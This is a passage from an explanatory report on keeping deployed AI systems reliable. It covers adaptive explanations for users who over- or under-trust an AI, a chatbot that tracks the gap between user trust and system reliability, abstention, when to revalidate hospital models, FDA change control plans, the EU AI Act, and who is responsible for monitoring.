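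Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they wrongly accepted or rejected its diagnoses. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust was 4 or lower, the system added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason added the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance to measure total inappropriate reliance. Supporting explanations reduced this total by 9 to 38% when trust was low and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19%. Reasons for doubt reduced it by 19 to 36% when trust was high and raised accuracy by 8 to 20%. These gains apply only to cases where the user and the AI first disagreed, and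 the 38% reduction came from the science task with an overconfident AI.

The accuracy figures are better evidence because the sum of two rates can stay the same while accuracy falls. In this section's first table, being cautious about everything leaves the sum at 80% but reduces the number of right answers from 60 to 56.

Showing supporting explanations all the time worked less well and made doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays without explanations on the science questions. A ten-second pause after the advice reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high, but a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. Users who saw supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the explanations' benefit may have come from the extra time.

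A further experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. When users with low or high trust disagreed with the model, the adaptive version raised their accuracy from 58% to 68%. It reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so it passes the two-part test.

The AI's accuracy stayed constant in all of these experiments, and the method could backfire if accuracy changed. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% and its users notice, so their trust drops to 3. The software would respond to this justified distrust with arguments for accepting the system's answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the system's actual reliability instead of treating all very high or very low trust as a problem.

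The software also has to estimate how much the user trusts it, because few people at work would rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from earlier results, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method finds most moments of low or high trust and raises few false alarms. They also warn that companies could use estimates of trust to manipulate people, and recommend telling users about the estimates.

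### Subtracting reliability from trust

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a chatbot prototype that compares a user's trust with the system's reliability while they work. It keeps two scores between 0 and 1, H for human trust and M for machine trustworthiness, and calculates the gap after each step t:

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t.$$

Ding and colleagues' prototype treats a gap above a threshold as over-trust and a gap equally far below zero as under-trust. In either case, it sends the user a message and can also give the language model an additional instruction. They set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring so that the prototype would react sooner when more was at stake.

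The human trust score depends mostly on whether users accept the chatbot's answers and partly on their ratings. The machine score depends on a researcher who watched each session, secretly inserted flaws and corrections, and judged how serious each one was. Fifteen people each used the prototype for one session, with 144 steps logged in total. The table follows one participant without legal training through a legal task.

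| Step | Event | H | M | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Researcher inserts a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | Participant's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Researcher inserts a second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant's trust falls | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | Chatbot corrects its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |

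The over-trust at step 5 is partly an artefact, because the prototype lowers M before the participant sees the flawed answer and updates H only afterwards.

The gap at step 1 has a different cause. Ding and colleagues took the starting value of M, 0.925, from the language model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. Participants' starting trust ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so all 15 sessions began in "under-trust" before the chatbot had answered anything. In that state, the prototype shows users a standard message that the system performs well in general and that they can rely on it. A high MMLU score is weak grounds for that advice if the task is to assess evidence in an employment dispute.

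Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting score should come from performance on the same kind of task, or that the prototype should make no judgement until it has enough evidence. They also see a problem with using a single score, which can only move up or down as a whole even if a user finds the chatbot's reasoning sound but its sources weak.

The thresholds did not work as intended either. The gap exceeded them on 103 of the 144 steps, and least often in the legal tasks, where the threshold was strictest. Standard messages alone left trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 steps where users were over-trusting. Correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap all six times that users were over-trusting, but it did so by improving the system, which raised M, and not by making users more careful.

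The study tested the prototype and was not designed to show whether it helps users make better decisions. An automatic version would also need a current measure of reliability on the task, so, like any other monitor, it would be delayed until the correct answers were available.

### Measures that do not depend on the user's judgement

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse in many fields. An organisation can rely less on users' judgement by withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. The system can decline to answer in individual cases, the organisation can restrict it to certain kinds of case, or staff can return to manual work.

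We can compare these options using an earlier example, in which 50 of 100 cases are of a new kind. The system is right on 90% of familiar cases and 50% of new ones, and a person working alone is right on 80% of both. We assume that the person accepts every answer the system gives and works alone when it gives none, and that the abstaining system also withholds its answer on 5% of familiar cases by mistake.

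| Policy | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Use the system for everything | 70 |
| System abstains on 26% of new cases | 74 |
| Do everything by hand | 80 |
| System abstains on 98% of new cases | 84 |
| Use the system only for familiar cases | 85 |

Abstaining beats manual work only if the system recognises more than about 68% of the new cases. The two better methods that Park and colleagues tested would easily exceed this threshold for photographs of faces but not for the second collection of skin images. Rabanser shows that someone can also abuse abstention by manipulating a model's uncertainty to deny people service while its accuracy stays high, and proposes checks that would expose this.

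A more ambitious approach, learning to defer, trains a system to decide which cases to answer and which to pass to a person. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that the requirements of this approach are often unrealistic. It may need people's predictions for every case, or correct answers that don't depend on those same people. If conditions change, an organisation would need such data for the new cases too.

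Restricting the system's use is simpler if staff can identify the affected cases from something they already know, such as the clinic or the scanner. A hospital can switch the model off for images from a new scanner and keep it for the rest. A company that uses a language model can keep it only for the kinds of tasks on which it still passes the company's regression tests. Restricting use in this way doesn't help when nobody knows which cases are affected, or when the system has become worse on all cases.

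People can work manually without a detector, but only if enough of them can still do the task well. If the person in the example had lost practice and got only 60 of the 100 cases right by hand, that would be ten fewer than by accepting every answer from the weakened system. A hospital that plans to fall back on manual work therefore has to let its doctors practise without the AI while the AI is still working well.

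## When does a system need to be validated again, and who is responsible?

Revalidation means testing a deployed system again. Staff need it to know whether the old test result still holds and, if they have stopped using a weakened system, when they can return to it. An organisation can revalidate a system on a fixed date, after a known change to the system or its setting, or when a monitor raises an alarm.

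### A date, a known change or an alarm

Suppose a hospital uses a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The table compares testing the model every January, testing it after any change that staff know about, and testing it after an alarm from a monitor that tracks the model's inputs and outputs but not the correct answers.

| What happens | Yearly test | Test after a known change | Test after an alarm |
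|---|---|---|---|
| A new scanner makes lungs look cloudier (covariate shift) | Detects it up to a year late | Detects it if someone reports the new scanner | Usually detects it |
| Pneumonia is rarer every summer (prevalence shift) | Misses it | Misses it unless staff count the season as a change | Probably detects it |
| Doctors adopt a new definition of pneumonia (concept drift) | Detects it late, if the test uses the new definition | Detects it if someone passes on the news | Misses it |
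| Patients slowly grow older | Detects any loss late | Misses it | Detects it late or not at all |
| The provider silently updates the model | Detects any loss late | Misses it | Detects it only if the outputs change enough |

A known change is the only trigger that lets the hospital test in advance, for example by running the model on images from the new scanner before any patient depends on them. But someone has to know about the change and realise that it matters to the model. Revalidating on a fixed date doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything, so it can catch problems that the other triggers miss, though often late.

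A good trigger for revalidation doesn't guarantee a good test. An overall figure can still hide drops in performance for small groups, and outcomes can still mislead when doctors' actions have changed them.

### The cost of testing often and the cost of waiting

People who want frequent revalidation cite the harm done while users rely on an old result. Those who want less of it cite the time it takes from experts, the shortage of correct answers to test against, and the delay to useful updates. Both sides have a point, as an example shows. A hospital has 20 cases a week and a model that is right on 90% of them. At a random time, the model's accuracy drops to 80%. Each time the hospital tests the model, it uses all the cases since the last test.

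| Test every | Cases per test | Margin of error at 90% accuracy | Average extra errors before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 87 | ±6 points | 4 |
| Quarter | 260 | ±4 points | 13 |
| Year | 1,040 | ±2 points | 52 |

Monthly tests would often miss the drop at first, even though they look best in the last column. On average, half of the month's cases would come from before the drop, and a fall of about 5 points is smaller than the margin of error. To measure accuracy to within 3 points, the hospital needs about 385 cases, which take 19 weeks to collect. A small hospital therefore can't get results this precise every month, however much it spends. Each such test would also take 32 hours of work if an expert spent five minutes establishing each correct answer.

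If a hospital waited 19 weeks to test an update that raises accuracy from 85% to 90%, the old version would make about 19 extra errors in the meantime. The hospital can usually avoid this delay by running the updated model on stored cases whose answers it already knows. It needs new cases mainly when its patients, equipment or definitions have changed, because the stored cases then no longer represent current use.

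There is no agreed rule for how often to test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it as NIST AI 800-4. Workshop participants asked whether events, the passage of time or both should determine when to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues leave these questions open.

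### What monitoring leaves out

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality (whether the system still works as intended)
- operations (whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service)
- human factors (how people interact with it)
- security
- compliance with laws and standards
- large-scale effects on people.

Repeating an accuracy test covers only part of the first category. A system could pass while its users had stopped checking its answers.

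Rao and colleagues call detecting drift a "barrier", meaning a known obstacle. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and complained that they lacked good sets of correct answers to test against. Feedback between people and AI is classed as a "gap", meaning that it has received too little attention. One participant wanted to know how to document the ways a system changes its users' behaviour. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so Rao and colleagues think researchers may have neglected them.

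The workshops, held in April and May 2025, had 33, 26 and 157 participants. The two smaller ones were by invitation only, and the organisers worked from notes instead of recordings. The results are therefore a good list of problems that practitioners recognise, but they don't show how common each problem is. They are also more about generative AI than about hospital prediction models.

### Approving future changes in advance

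In the US, the maker of a medical device may have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it can sell a changed version. For AI, this could mean a new application each time the maker retrains a model. A predetermined change control plan avoids these repeat applications. The FDA released its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

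The guidance recommends that a plan describe the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original application. The maker can then introduce the changes it described without applying again for each one.

For example, the maker of the chest X-ray model might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker could commit to testing each version on 1,000 separate X-rays and releasing it only if it finds at least 90% of pneumonia cases and does no worse than the old version on any scanner. This plan would not cover a later change to make the model find broken ribs as well.

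Such plans make updates faster without removing the tests, but the maker chooses those tests before it knows how conditions will change. If the 1,000 X-rays all date from before the first sale, a new version could pass five years later and still do badly on that year's patients. A plan that specifies how to collect new test cases would handle such changes better than one that names a fixed set. The plan also covers only changes to the device, so it doesn't require a new test when a hospital's patients change but the model stays the same.

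The FDA took up that second problem in a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. It observed that makers mainly test many of these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked what should trigger a closer evaluation, how organisations define and respond to a decline, and how users' behaviour affects performance over time. It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinical care. The request, which was open for comment until 1 December 2025, was for discussion only and placed no new duties on makers or hospitals.

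### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Examples in the National Law Review include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses outside regulated products, the maker carries out this assessment itself.

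Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Recital 128 gives examples, including a new operating system, a new software architecture or a new intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the maker specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's change control plans and has the same limit, since all the examples are changes to the system or its purpose rather than to the conditions it is used in. A hospital that starts seeing older patients or using a new scanner would have to rely on the Act's monitoring rules instead.

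Those rules require makers to monitor their systems after sale so that they can correct problems in good time (Recital 155). Each maker must write a monitoring plan as part of its technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, dropped the idea of a compulsory template for these plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

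Under Article 15, makers of systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement less clearly covers a model that its maker keeps fixed in use but retrains once a year on outcomes that doctors have already altered by acting on its predictions.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the systems according to the maker's instructions. The Paderborn experiments, which used a general warning, suggest that awareness of over-reliance may not help much by itself.

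These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the first date from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

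Many older systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a maker has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that type of system only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed lost performance without any change in design. A private hospital could therefore keep using systems like them without these rules ever applying, although medical device laws would still apply. The exemption also gives makers a reason to put off redesigning an old system that needs it.

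### The "responsibility vacuum"

A hospital may accept that its AI systems need revalidation but have nobody responsible for doing it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, 19 of them in the US, for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Ten worked in clinical informatics, which deals with hospitals' data and computer systems. The others were five legal or ethics experts, three clinicians and three computer scientists.

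Nearly all of them talked about models getting worse or having problems from the start, yet none described a well-funded, structured plan for maintaining the models. A senior informatics doctor at a large academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, so the hospital began by asking for a check at least once a year. A computer scientist described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. Any model that used those results would have had wrong inputs.

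The interviewees disagreed about who should do the monitoring. One machine-learning researcher doubted that researchers should have to make sure a deployment goes well, and thought hospital IT departments were too overwhelmed by old software to take it on. Clinicians often lack the time and technical knowledge. They also see too few similar cases, so several nurses might each notice one strange error in the same group of patients without anyone connecting the errors. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor as the last safeguard to leaving only the goalkeeper on a football pitch. When trained engineers leave for better-paid jobs, they take their knowledge of the models with them.

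Owens and colleagues argue that this neglect is partly strategic, because institutions may avoid liability for harm they never knew about. The interviews show only that people knew about the problem and gave it low priority, often out of fear of being left behind. Lack of money and staff could explain much of that without any wish to remain ignorant. The researchers also interviewed a small sample, found through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, so the study can't show how common the vacuum is.

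Some interviewees suggested remedies from other fields. One wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with a check of the data and the model's performance every three months. Another pointed to US hospital laboratories, which must validate even FDA-approved tests locally and appoint a director who is responsible for them. A similar director for AI would address the lack of clear responsibility more directly than a service manual, which helps only if somebody has the job of following it.

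### What makers, organisations and users can observe

A sensible division of duties depends on who can observe what.

| | Can observe | Usually cannot observe | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Changes to the model, and problems across many customers if they report them | Local equipment, workflow and outcomes | Test every version, warn customers, repair the model |
| Deploying organisation | Its own patients or customers, equipment, outcomes and staff behaviour | Unannounced changes to the model, and faults too rare to show up at one site | Retest locally, restrict the system or switch it off |
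| Individual user | Details of a case that the data leave out | The overall error rate | Reject an answer, report a suspected error |

No single party can handle revalidation alone. A maker won't know that a hospital's laboratory has changed its software unless the hospital reports it, and the hospital needs to hear about the maker's updates to time its own tests. The EU's 2026 amendments partly address this problem by requiring a company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model to agree in writing with that supplier on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The agreement could require notice of every update, which would reduce the risk that an audit goes out of date without anyone knowing.

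Individual users have the least information, so it makes little sense to hold them responsible for discovering a general decline. They can be expected to report errors they recognise if reporting is easy and somebody reads the reports. Rao and colleagues note that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. A nurse can report a suspicion to the hospital, which can test it, but someone who asks a chatbot about symptoms at home has no such organisation and depends on the provider or outside researchers to repeat the tests.
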